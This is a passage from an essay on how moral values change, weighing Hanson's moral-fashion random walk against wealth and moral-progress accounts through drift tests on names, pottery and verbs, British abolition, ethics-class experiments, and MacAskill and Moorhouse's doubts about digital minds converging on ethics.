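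Fashions in morals would do little lasting harm if societies that adopted bad ones soon failed. Hanson thinks they used to. A few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of small, poor cultures, and famine, disease or a stronger neighbour could destroy any that made too many mistakes. Today there are only a few large cultures, and, as he objected to Morris, they are too rich and peaceful for selection to do much. On The Jim Rutt Show he adds that corporate cultures decay even though managers have money at stake and can dismiss almost anyone. Bankruptcy removes the worst of them, but nothing comparable happens to a civilization. Meanwhile, people have come to admire activists who change morals, so new moral ideas arrive faster while fewer of the bad ones fail. (He sees no reason for digital minds to differ in this if they admire activists as we do.)

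Hanson contrasts his view with the essayist Paul Graham's, who also believes in moral fashions. As Hanson reads him, Graham thinks that each age distorts a few of its morals at random, within limits, so we could correct ours by averaging what other ages believed. That would work if values were pulled toward a centre, but Hanson thinks they follow a random walk in a much larger space. Averaging past values would then give us roughly the values people used to hold, which might not suit a society like ours.

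The argument about status is plausible, but it fits clothes better than morals. Hanson says that fashions are most common in things that individuals can choose for themselves and change easily, and most moral rules aren't like that. Someone who rejects a society's rules about marriage may lose friends and work, whereas someone who stops wearing a hat risks only a few odd looks. So by his criteria, disagreement about standards should make morals more subject to fashion, but the penalties for breaking with everyone else should make them less so.

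A more serious difficulty is that fashionable people abandon a fashion once everyone has it. Opposition to slavery was once a minority cause, but when nearly everyone in rich countries came to share it, the elite did not go back to defending slavery to stand out. Hanson could say that activists gain status by moving on to a new cause and leave the old victory in place, which seems closer to what happened. But if each generation of activists has to go further than the last, values would have momentum or a constant push, and we would no longer expect them to wander at random.

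### Does moral change have a direction?

A reader of *Beware Moral Fashion* asked Hanson why he called the process a random walk at all. To this reader it looked like a walk in a particular direction, which utilitarianism roughly describes. (Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being.)

People easily see directions in random walks. In half of all long walks where a fair coin decides each step, the walker never returns to the starting point after the midpoint. Someone who started watching at the midpoint would see the walker always on the same side of the start, and might well think there was a reason. It is also easy to name a direction afterwards, because wherever a population with 25 values ends up, a clever observer can usually think of a principle that fits the change.

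Chance seldom moves many independent values in the same direction. If ten such values are each equally likely to become more or less tolerant, all ten will become more tolerant only about once in a thousand times. Tolerance of different religions, races and sexual tastes has grown in many rich countries over the same period. These attitudes are linked, so they count as far fewer than ten independent cases, but their shared rise still seems better evidence that change has a direction than the long rise of any single value. Schwitzgebel has proposed using history to test whether moral change differs from chance. Researchers running such a test should at least specify the direction they expect before looking at the data.

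Hanson allows for values to drift in a particular direction. He calls the process a random walk that is "not necessarily zero mean", which means it can include a constant push. This answers the reader, but over a long enough time a steady push accounts for most of where values end up, and fashion alone doesn't explain the direction of the push. The push could come from wealth, moral learning, or activists who compete to extend the last generation's victories. Hanson accepts that some changes in values are evolved responses to circumstances, such as population density and death rates, but thinks that most recent change is fashion. He doesn't measure how much of the change is due to each.

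Hanson argued earlier that a steady trend counts against moral learning. For the same reason, such a trend would also count against a pure random walk, which is something of a problem for him here.

His most defensible claim is that values are moving away from those that help societies last, which could be true whether values wander or move in a steady direction. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he points to falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population and eventually halt innovation. If he is right that modern values are the cause, this is strong evidence that they are maladaptive. It isn't evidence about whether they are mistaken, because a society could hold true moral beliefs and still have too few children to survive.

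### Tests on pots and names

Researchers usually test for drift by calculating what chance copying alone would produce and comparing that with a record of what happened. The archaeologist Neiman did this in a 1995 article on pottery made in southern Illinois between about 200 BC and AD 600. He used a formula from genetics to predict how varied the decorations would be if potters copied one another at random. The actual variety was close to the prediction, so he concluded that drift was mainly responsible.

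Later work on pottery made in western Germany between 5300 and 4850 BC shows how fragile such conclusions can be. As Billiard and Alvergne recount, one team found that the decorations varied about as much as chance would predict. Another team looked at different statistics for the same pots and found signs that potters in the later phase had preferred novelty. Researchers who developed a method for following the decorations through time also rejected chance copying.

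Studies of first names ran into the same problem. In many countries a few names are very common and most are rare, in roughly the proportions that random copying would produce. *You Name It* (Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues, 2012) found an almost perfect match in Norway. But most of the thousand or so names it followed over some 120 years rose and fell smoothly, in a way that chance couldn't explain. Random fluctuations around these curves were small. Outside events clearly affected only five names, including those of two newborn princesses and Fred, Norwegian for "peace", which became popular at the end of the Second World War. Norwegian surnames, which people inherit, did behave much as drift predicts.

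They attribute the rise and fall to delay. Parents judge how common a name is from the people they know, who were named years or decades earlier. So they keep choosing a name after it has become more common among babies than they would like, and notice only later. Moral change might overshoot in the same way if people judge what is still daring by the views of their parents' generation, though holding a common moral opinion doesn't cause the inconvenience of sharing a name with classmates.

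In *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, Newberry and Plotkin (2021) measured how a baby name's growth in popularity depends on how common it already is. In American records of 245 million people from 1935 onward, names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4 percent a year on average, while names given to more than one in 100 shrank by 1.6 percent a year. If parents copied names at random, the probability of a pattern this strong would be below 0.0001. Names in France, Norway and the Netherlands showed similar patterns.

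They also studied more than 50 million registrations of purebred dogs between 1926 and 2005. Rare breeds again grew faster than common ones, and breeds had booms and busts. A simulation in which each new breed was slightly more attractive than the one before reproduced both patterns. This is much like the process Hanson has in mind, because collectors keep moving on to newer breeds even though the dogs don't get better.

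But moral views probably respond to popularity in the opposite way. Parents may avoid a name because their neighbours have used it, but few people give up a belief in honesty because their neighbours share it. People also tend to criticise and exclude those with unusual moral views, which helps common views stay common. Newberry and Plotkin note that such pressure can entrench a single option. Values under this pressure should stay the same for long periods and then change quickly if a new view gains enough support, rather than follow a random walk or a cycle.

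The results on biblical names may be a better guide to how morals change. These names grew faster than others at every level of popularity, and made up nearly 40 percent of the most common names but only 2 percent of the rarest. Parents apparently cared about what the names meant as well as how common they were. People surely choose moral views partly for their meaning too.

### Tests on language

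Historians of language have better records than archaeologists, because they can count how often writers used each of two competing forms. *Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016) examined 36 English verbs with two past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", in American texts from 1810 to 2009. It first showed that chance copying can produce an S-shaped curve, in which a new form spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Linguists have often taken this curve as a sign that speakers preferred the new form, so a test is needed to distinguish preference from chance.

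Their method was the Frequency Increment Test, also from genetics. If v is the share of one form at the start of a period and v′ its share at the end, the test uses

Y = (v′ − v) / √(2v(1 − v) × elapsed time).

This division makes changes comparable, because chance changes a form's frequency more over long periods and when both forms are common. Under drift the values of Y should average zero, and a t-test shows whether their average is too far from zero to be likely by chance. This is a test for a constant push, in the terms of the table above.

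Ahern and colleagues found selection in six of the 36 verbs. Four were becoming irregular, among them "sneak" and "light", and two were becoming regular. For most of the rest, including "burn" and "spill", they could not reject drift. They also studied the rise of "do", as when "you asked not" became "you did not ask". They found selection in negative statements and commands but couldn't reject drift in questions, where "do" had become common earlier. They suggest that "do" first spread in questions by chance, and that speakers then preferred it elsewhere for consistency. If morals change in a similar way, it would be a mistake to ask whether a value spread by chance or for a reason, since it might start spreading by chance and then spread further for a reason.

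In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018), Karjus, Kirby and colleagues repeated the analysis of the verbs with different ways of dividing the years into periods. They usually found selection in three to seven verbs, much as before, but the verbs varied with the division. Only four verbs showed selection under most divisions.

Guerrero Montero and colleagues then used a more accurate approximation of the Wright-Fisher model and compared how well it explained the record with and without selection. Ten verbs, including "burn" and "spill", now looked most likely to be under selection, so some of the earlier evidence for drift came from limitations of the earlier test. For most of the verbs, though, drift remained hard to rule out. They also applied the method to Spanish spelling reforms of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It estimated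 the dates of the reforms fairly accurately without using them as input, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to detect a law's effect on people's values.

A test can fail to reject random drift because it has too little data, so the failure isn't evidence that drift occurred. *Detecting directional forces in the evolution of grammar* (2021) tested 19 verbs for drift as they changed from forms like "is arrived" to "has arrived". It classed only "bound" and "go" as drifting at random, but even with the largest collections of texts available, it had too little data to test any verb reliably. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) warns that rejections of drift are also hard to interpret, because quite different processes can lead to nearly the same predictions.

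### Could we test moral values?

The tests in Billiard and Alvergne's review cover pottery, first names, dog breeds, popular songs and keywords in scientific papers, but not moral values. The later studies above add verbs and other points of grammar. Even for these subjects, researchers have studied drift less than selection. Billiard and Alvergne complained of this in 2017, and *A Computational Model for Measuring Adaptability Among U.S. Farmers* (2026) still describes cultural drift as underexplored.

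Researchers could apply the same methods to the World Values Survey, but it has had so few rounds that even the best-covered countries have only a handful of data points. Sampling error would also hide any drift. With 1,200 respondents, a survey's estimate of an evenly divided opinion has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. In a country of ten million, chance copying should move the true share by about a ninetieth of that in a generation, which no survey of this size could detect. Large changes, like the one in Australia, are easy to detect and far too big to come from chance copying, but fashion, wealth and moral learning could each produce them.

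The Frequency Increment Test could also be misleading about moral fashion. If a view becomes more popular and then falls back to where it began, its average change is close to zero, so the test may well classify the change as drift even if people adopted and dropped the view for predictable reasons. For the same reason, the test would often classify changes in the popularity of Norwegian first names as drift.

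A pattern in names and dog breeds offers a better way to test Hanson's claim. Billiard and Alvergne report that the names and breeds that become popular fastest also tend to lose popularity fastest. If moral views are fashions of the same kind, the views that spread fastest should be the first to decline. Acceptance of homosexuality in Canada, which rose steeply between 2000 and 2020, should then be unusually likely to fall, even if Canadians stay rich and nobody discovers a new argument against it.

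## Could values improve as scientific theories do?

If Canadians came to accept homosexuality because they found good reasons to, rather than because it was fashionable, the change should last. People who understand why an old view was mistaken have little reason to return to it, just as chemists have no reason to return to phlogiston. The progress account's comparison with science is partly right, because people do discover moral mistakes, often by learning that they had the facts wrong. But morality mostly lacks the methods science has for making people notice their mistakes, and there is little evidence on how far moral reasoning has changed the beliefs of whole societies.

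### What makes science progress

Scientists learn partly from observations that contradict their expectations. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure how the Earth's motion affects the speed of light, and found almost no effect, though most physicists had expected one. In ethics, philosophers often give a role similar to that of observations to **considered judgements**, the moral judgements that people make calmly, knowing the relevant facts and having nothing to gain. In John Rawls's method, reflective equilibrium, we look for principles that fit our considered judgements, and where a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever seems less certain, until everything fits.

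Suppose an em believes that nobody may end a mind that wants to go on living, but also that its clan may delete a copy made for an afternoon's work, even if by evening the copy has changed its mind and wants to go on living. The em has to give up one of these beliefs, and noticing the conflict may surprise it as an experiment surprises a physicist. But a physicist's instrument works the same way whatever she believes, while the em's judgement about the copy comes from the same upbringing as its principle. Two ems with different upbringings could each reach consistent views and still disagree.

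People can also get evidence by trying out different ways of life, which John Stuart Mill called experiments in living. As Rehren and Blunden (2024) note in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has suggested that such experiments drive moral progress by teaching people what kinds of society are possible. For example, many opponents of women's suffrage predicted that letting women vote would ruin family life, and people could check this prediction once some countries had done it. But an experiment like this tests a factual prediction, so it settles a moral argument only if both sides agree on what would count as a bad result.

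Public criticism also works better in science, where a chemist's rivals gain by showing that a result she published is false. The people best placed to criticise a moral practice are often its victims, and those who profit from it can stop them from speaking. People also suffer too little from their own moral mistakes. Slave owners got rich from slavery, for example, while an engineer who is wrong about the strength of steel may see her bridge fall down.

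When laboratories in hostile countries independently measure the same charge for the electron, the best explanation is that they have measured it correctly. Agreement in ethics is harder to interpret. Confucian, Jewish and Christian texts all contain versions of the Golden Rule, but any society whose members have to cooperate would find such a rule useful, whether or not it is true. Some agreement results from pressure. Forethought cites the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

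The comparison with science is strongest for errors of fact. A man who thinks women should not be judges because they can't follow legal arguments may change his mind when he meets women who can. In *A Better Ape* (2022), the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell make this kind of case central to their theory of moral progress. They think people dislike treating similar cases differently, so when people learn that two groups are alike in the ways that matter, or that one group suffers more than they had realised, they revise their moral views. If so, better information should tend to improve people's values, though not those of someone who already knows all the facts and doesn't care.

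### What "better" would mean

Richard Boyd defended the comparison with science in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). He thought goodness is a natural property that we can study, somewhat like health. Friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life and other things that satisfy human needs tend to support one another. For Boyd, goodness consists of this cluster of goods and whatever holds it together, and a society's values are better if they reflect a more accurate understanding of goodness. He answered the objection that moral judgements depend on upbringing by arguing that scientific observations also depend on the theories scientists have learned. Science could still progress because some early theories were roughly true. Boyd's argument therefore requires early moral beliefs to have been roughly true as well, which is much harder to check.

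Peter Railton offered a different realist theory in *Moral Realism* (1986). He said that a person's good is what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed and reasoned well. A social arrangement is morally better if it does more for everyone's good in this sense, counting each person equally. Railton also described how societies might improve their arrangements without anyone studying ethics. People whose interests a society ignores become discontented, and their unrest gives everyone else a reason to take them into account. This process works only for those who can cause unrest. Forethought points out that chickens can't go on strike. People could also design digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it.

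Philip Kitcher explains moral progress without appealing to independent moral facts. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he thinks people make moral progress when they change their practices to overcome their problems. A society can get rid of a bad practice without knowing what a perfect society would be, just as a doctor can make progress against malaria without knowing what perfect health would be. According to a review of *The Ethical Project* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kitcher holds that people developed norms in response to the limits of human altruism, and that ethics progresses as it serves its function better.

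Someone has to decide what counts as a problem. A slave-owning society might solve the problem of rebellion by teaching slaves to be content, and its owners would call this progress. Kitcher can reply that we should ask what people would agree to in an ideal conversation that included everyone's perspective, where slaves would understand their situation and reject it. This is a good reply, but it relies on a rule that everyone must be included, which slave owners would dispute. Rottschaefer (2012) argues that Kitcher's theory needs moral truth and moral properties after all. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) also question whether he has given an adequate account of moral objectivity. Kitcher may not need one for practical purposes, because most people who argue about slavery today already accept that everyone counts, but he would need one to explain why a population of minds that rejected this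 would be mistaken.

### Why did Britain abolish slavery?

Nearly everyone who believes in moral progress counts the abolition of slavery as an example. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807. In 1833 it voted to free the slaves in most British colonies and to pay their owners £20 million, or about 40 percent of the government's annual spending.

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the sugar plantations of the British West Indies became less valuable to Britain after American independence, while the new industrialists wanted free trade and cheaper sugar. In his view, the moral campaigners won because slavery had lost its most powerful defenders. If Williams is right, the economy changed first, and the moral beliefs that spread were the ones that suited it, much as Morris would expect.

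Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade. If so, economic decline can't explain the ban. The size of the compensation also suggests that slaves were still worth a great deal to their owners in 1833. More than a million people signed petitions against slavery that year, and most of them had little to gain from abolition.

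A purely moral explanation doesn't easily account for why arguments against slavery convinced millions of Britons around 1800 when they had convinced so few people before. Aristotle had already mentioned people who thought slavery was unnatural and unjust. Kumar and Campbell would say that Britons had learned more about the slaves and how owners treated them. The philosopher Agnes Tam, whom Rehren and Blunden quote, thinks the campaigners succeeded by giving Britons reasons to redefine British honour. Her explanation combines argument with status, so it could support either the progress account or Hanson's theory of moral fashion.

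Slaves also helped to free themselves. Those in the French colony that became Haiti won their freedom by war, and tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831. Railton would expect such rebellions to matter, because they made slavery more expensive and dangerous for people who had ignored the slaves' interests.

Emancipation then became an experiment in living. Many abolitionists had promised that free workers would grow sugar more cheaply than slaves. Instead, many freed people left the plantations, and sugar production fell sharply. Yet Parliament never came close to restoring slavery. By then, it seems, Britons objected to slavery itself, not just to its inefficiency. Their objection had limits, though. From 1846 Parliament phased out the extra duty on foreign sugar, and Britons bought a good deal of slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil.

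The most plausible explanation is that moral conviction was necessary but not enough on its own. Britain could afford abolition, most of the petitioners owned no slaves, and rebellions had made it riskier to do nothing. Forethought notes that many other countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, so we can't count each of them as an independent discovery that slavery is wrong.

### Does moral reasoning change societies?

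Rehren and Blunden argue that we have no idea whether moral reasoning directly causes moral progress, that is, whether enough people reason their way to better beliefs to change their society. They set aside the possibility that reasoning causes progress indirectly, when a few people think of a good argument and everyone else adopts the conclusion out of conformity or because the law has changed. An indirect effect would be enough for the progress account only if societies tended to copy their better reasoners, since conformity can spread bad conclusions as easily as good ones.

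Their main target is Kumar and Campbell, who cite three papers as evidence that people change their moral opinions to make them consistent. All three are about the order in which people consider moral dilemmas. In one experiment, people judged whether it was right to save five people by killing one through direct physical contact, and whether it was right to save five in a way that killed one as a side effect. They were more likely to rate the two actions alike if they considered the physical killing first. Kumar and Campbell infer that people saw no relevant difference between the cases and adjusted their answers.

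Rehren and Blunden object that psychologists have other explanations for this result, and that the effect was only about half a point on a seven-point scale. Someone who comes to reject slavery changes her mind by much more. Small changes could add up if people reasoned about morality often and the changes lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study showing that either happens. Rehren also reviewed experiments that encouraged people to reflect or made it harder for them, and most found no significant effect on moral judgement.

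In the historical evidence, by contrast, the changes are large enough, but we can't tell what caused them. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 30 read about conditions on slave ships and a different 30 turn against slavery. Knowledge and disapproval have both risen by 30 percentage points, yet none of the readers has changed their mind. Even if the same people had done both, they might have turned against slavery first and read about it afterwards. Or a common cause could explain both changes. Rehren and Blunden suggest that better economic conditions might make people more concerned about other groups and more interested in learning about them, which is close to the wealth account.

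Better information might also change people's minds through their feelings. Research suggests that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge of the other group. This might still count as moral learning if empathy makes people notice suffering they had overlooked. But it would be a different process from the one Kumar and Campbell describe.

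No historical case could meet Rehren and Blunden's standards, because nobody recorded what thousands of individual Britons knew and believed each year. The wealth and drift accounts would also be hard to support by those standards. So the lack of evidence is a reason to be unsure about moral reasoning, but not to prefer another explanation.

### What students ate after studying the ethics of meat

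Some experiments come closer to what Rehren and Blunden want. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, then discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute video with footage from factory farms. The others read and discussed an argument for giving to charity. In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43 percent of the students who had been assigned the article on meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others.

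The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Singer and Cokelet predicted that the students would buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change. His earlier research gave him some reason for doubt, since philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat was wrong, but reported eating it about as often. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013), a review of the few existing studies, had also found no overall effect of ethics teaching on behaviour.

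In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the experiment with 730 students, all of whom studied the argument against eating meat. They had receipts for 113 of these students and for 226 who were not in the classes. They also describe a study by Jalil and colleagues at Occidental College, where economics students learned how meat production affects the climate and how a vegetarian diet affects health. The table shows the share of purchases that contained meat. The Riverside figures leave out purchases below $4.99, many of which were snacks.

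| Students | Before the class | After the class | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, 2017 | 52% | 45% | 52% before and after |
| Riverside, 2019 | 51% | 42% | No change |
| Occidental College | About 58% | About 54% at first, then back to roughly the earlier level by the end of the year | About 65–67% throughout |

Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. A reading and an hour's discussion changed what students bought, at least for a while. The size of the effect is less certain. In the first experiment, the researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and in each group only 10 percent of those who used them bought a meal without meat. The second experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one's.

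It isn't clear that arguments caused the change. All the teachers who led the first discussions of meat were vegetarians, so students may have copied them or wanted to please them. In the second experiment, the teachers had various diets, and opinions changed even among students whose teachers said they ate meat. Half the students watched the video in class, which had no detectable effect on their opinions but may have affected what they bought. These results make it more likely that the reading and discussion mattered, but a discussion involves social pressure as well as argument.

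The experiments also test only whether teaching can change values, not whether it improves them. The assigned reading argued only one side, and a well-written article in favour of eating meat might have moved students the other way. Arguments can also fail or backfire. In the first experiment, students who had studied the case for charity were slightly less inclined to give up expensive luxuries than those who had studied the case against eating meat.

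### Safety and threat

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think that moral progress depends on material conditions as well as good arguments. To explain how people come to include outsiders in their moral concern, they argue in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016) that evolution gave humans a flexible morality. People who detect signs of danger from other groups as they grow up develop a morality that excludes outsiders, much as some water fleas grow armour when they detect predators. These signs include violence, exploitation, competition for resources and disease. People who grow up without them can develop a more inclusive morality.

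Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* describes inclusive morality as a "luxury good" that becomes widespread and lasting only in very favourable conditions. It can shrink if the old dangers return, or if enough people believe they have. For our ancestors, trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while distrusting a harmless one meant only a lost chance to cooperate. Evolution therefore probably made people too quick to see threats, which politicians can exploit. Nazi Germany's manual for schoolteachers told them to teach the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades".

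This is close to the version of Hanson's theory in which safety matters more than income. But Buchanan and Powell think safety only makes an inclusive morality possible, and that people still have to develop the ideas and institutions that support it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses that they see no uniform tendency toward progress.

If Buchanan and Powell are right, moral knowledge is more fragile than scientific knowledge. A frightened country may close its laboratories, but its people don't usually go back to believing that the Sun goes round the Earth. Still, fear may not destroy everything people have learned. When propagandists describe their victims as rats or cockroaches, they change who seems human, but people still believe that humans deserve some moral concern. Buchanan and Powell observe that propagandists wouldn't need such descriptions if people didn't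 already believe this.

As with Inglehart's theory, it is unclear whether ems copied from adults who grew up in safety would change their values when life became dangerous. The propaganda in Buchanan and Powell's examples was aimed at both children and adults, so those examples don't settle the question. If adults respond to new threats, a single war between clans could make ems hostile to outsiders within months.

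### Would digital minds agree if they had long enough?

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, August 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that even in good conditions, we shouldn't expect digital minds to correct one another's mistakes and eventually agree about ethics. We might expect this because digital minds could think about ethics for much longer than humans have. Humans have had little time for it, and most have been occupied with other things, while a digital mind could reflect for thousands of subjective years without getting tired or forgetting its earlier arguments.

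The agreement MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind would require most people with power to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and to want to act on it. These people would need to care about doing what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and not just about a cause they already believe is best. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that only a narrow range of possible futures would achieve most of the value the future could have, so agreement on broad principles would not be enough.

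People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but perhaps because these are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose one group thinks a good life means pleasure, and another thinks it means getting what one wants. Both will want to cure diseases. But once technology lets them create almost any kind of life, the first group might aim for permanent bliss with hardly any desires left, and the second would see little value in that.

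Past moral progress doesn't reassure them either. Modern people naturally approve of the process that produced modern values, and Huemer has to account for this bias when he argues from the spread of liberal values. By some standards, values have also worsened. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they slaughtered more than 70 billion land animals a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider what would follow if there were moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Reflection might lead everyone to them, but the truth could be so strange that people wouldn't want to act on it. Some philosophers think that believing an act to be right necessarily gives a person some motivation to do it. If so, people might avoid learning moral truths that would require large sacrifices. If not, people might learn the truth and ignore it, as many do when they accept that they should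 give more to charity.

If there are **no such truths**, people will want to act on whatever views they reach, but they have less reason to reach the same ones. Even two utilitarians who think only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. People also differ in how they want to reflect, such as in how much they trust simple principles over strong intuitions. Suppose a near-best future requires correct answers to 20 independent questions, and two minds have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each. They would agree on all 20 only about 12 percent of the time.

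MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to a partly random walk. People who start together and each walk ten metres are still close, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. This depends on whether anything pulls them back. In the model of drift with a pull toward a centre, with k = 0.1 as before, the expected gap between two minds after t rounds of reflection is

gap = 0.9^t × (starting gap) + (1 − 0.9^t) × (gap between their centres).

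After 40 rounds, less than 2 percent of the starting gap remains. Minds that share a centre therefore end up close together however far apart they began, except for random differences, but no amount of reflection will bring together minds whose centres differ. So the disagreement is about whether anything would give different minds the same centre. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that something might. The arguments for the correct view could be much stronger than those for its rivals, or having a good experience could itself incline a mind to believe that it is good.

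One reply to MacAskill and Moorhouse is that values can improve without this kind of agreement. Physicists made enormous progress without a final theory, and digital minds might all give up cruelty and slavery while disagreeing forever about the best use of distant galaxies. This reply seems right, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument does little to weaken the modest form of the progress account. But their argument does count against letting digital minds run the future on the grounds that they would eventually work out what is best.

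Defenders of progress can also appeal to Railton's kind of realism. On this view, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself with full information, so moral truths about her own life are unlikely to seem alien to her once she understands them. But she might still not care about what is good for other people. On Railton's theory, different things would also be good for different minds. Ems share human needs, so they could agree about a great deal. An AI that wants only to press a red button could understand what was good for ems and have no interest in providing it.

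MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this middle position, in which humans agree with one another but not with AIs. They think human nature is too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target, so either something in the world would lead very different minds to the same view, or there would be almost no agreement. This follows if the target is as narrow as they think, but shared human needs might be enough to lead ems to agree on a wider one.

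Their doubts about motivation seem weaker for digital minds than for humans. They compare a person told the results of millions of years of reflection to a Sumerian priest told that online privacy matters. An explanation probably wouldn't persuade the priest, but living long enough to use the internet might. An em with thousands of subjective years could live through the experiences and arguments that changed its mind, without having to trust an adviser's report. But it would still have to want open-ended reflection. Many people would rather not risk losing their religion or their special concern for their families, and ems copied from them might refuse for the same reason, or have their values fixed before they started.

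Minds that don't fully agree might still be able to compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if most people wanted a fairly ordinary utopia and a minority wanted as much well-being as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. They think compromise is more likely than agreement to lead to a very good future, though threats and unequal power could prevent it from working.

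Researchers could use ems to test some of this. They could ask ems from a hundred cultures to spend a thousand subjective years thinking about ethics, with access to the same facts but no contact with one another. If their views converged, that would be evidence for the progress account that human history can't provide, because real societies copy, conquer and trade with one another. But the ems would all be emulations of human brains, so their agreement could reflect human nature rather than moral truth. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to include minds not based on human brains.

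## Can history tell wealth, drift and progress apart?

Human history is the only evidence so far on how values change over centuries, because nobody can yet compare a hundred isolated populations of ems. It counts strongly against the idea that each moral value drifts independently of the others. It helps much less in deciding whether wealth or moral progress explains the changes, because many societies have become richer, better informed and more liberal at about the same time over the past two centuries.

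### Huemer's argument

Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that this history is evidence for moral truth. He lists nine matters on which views have changed: war, murder, slavery, democracy, votes for women, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonial rule. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval governments executed people for gossip and for stealing cabbages. By modern standards, no country was a democracy in 1800, and about half were in 2011, when his data end. Slavery is now illegal everywhere.

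Huemer also gives evidence that attitudes changed, because murder rates and laws aren't themselves beliefs. In 1804 the vice president of the United States, Aaron Burr, killed the former treasury secretary Alexander Hamilton in a duel over some insults, which would be unthinkable for respected politicians now. Huemer thinks Gandhi's protests worked because the British had a conscience, whereas Genghis Khan would have had Gandhi killed.

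The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Views on all nine matters moved in a liberal direction, over centuries, in nearly every society.
2. This doesn't look like chance, because the changes fit together. All of them express equal respect for persons.
3. Genes can't explain it. Racial segregation lost its respectability in America within a few decades, and there is no reason to think that racists had begun to have fewer children.
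4. Local causes can explain one change in one country. Lincoln freed slaves partly to win a war, for example, but slavery also ended in countries that had no such war, and it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated causes had produced all nine changes.
5. If people have some access to moral truth, and liberal views are roughly true, we should expect societies to converge on them slowly, as they have converged on the age of the Earth.
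6. Moral truth is therefore the best explanation.

Huemer claims that people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so if slavery is unjust, we could expect people to notice eventually and then abolish it. He doesn't claim that the injustice itself caused anyone to abolish it. Mathematical facts don't cause anything either, he says, yet people learn them.

Huemer thinks most people absorb the views around them, and even the best reformers see only a little further than their neighbours. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but refused to tolerate atheists, whose oaths he thought worthless. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could go further. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are less biased than their opponents and more likely to be writers, professors or leaders.

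This last claim is the weakest part of the mechanism, because writers and professors can spread a bad idea as effectively as a good one. In the early twentieth century many of them supported eugenics, and several countries forcibly sterilised people as a result. Huemer needs influential reformers to be right more often than wrong. He infers that they are from his view that moral judgement is a skill, but he does not test the claim.

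### Nine coin tosses, or one?

If values drifted at random, the probability of this pattern would depend on whether the nine views moved independently. Suppose each view follows a random walk and is equally likely to end on the liberal or the illiberal side of where it began. If the walks are independent, the chance that all nine end on the liberal side is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. If a single factor drives all nine, they must end on the same side, so the chance is 1 in 2.

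The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that each view's total movement is the sum of a shared part, S, and a part of its own, T₁ to T₉, and that all ten parts are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. All nine views end on the liberal side only if every T is greater than −S, which makes −S the smallest of ten numbers. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 10. A moderate link between the views makes the pattern about fifty times as likely as it would be if they moved independently.

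Even these figures favor Huemer's view slightly too much. If all nine views had moved the other way, philosophers might well have called that progress too. The chance that all nine would move together in either direction is twice as high in each case: 1 in 256, 1 in 5, or certainty.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, gives good reasons to think the links were strong. Slavery was often a racist practice, so its opponents and the opponents of racism shared arguments. The end of empires helped to spread democracy, and campaigners for women and for black Americans both appealed to rights. Countries also influenced one another. They negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together at the United Nations, after a war that had shocked most of them, rather than each arriving at it separately.

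Scott Alexander's dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* makes the same point with neckties. Important men wear them in France, Russia, China and Nigeria, but nobody concludes that ties are the objectively correct thing to wear. One of the speakers adds that India's parliament was influenced by Britain's.

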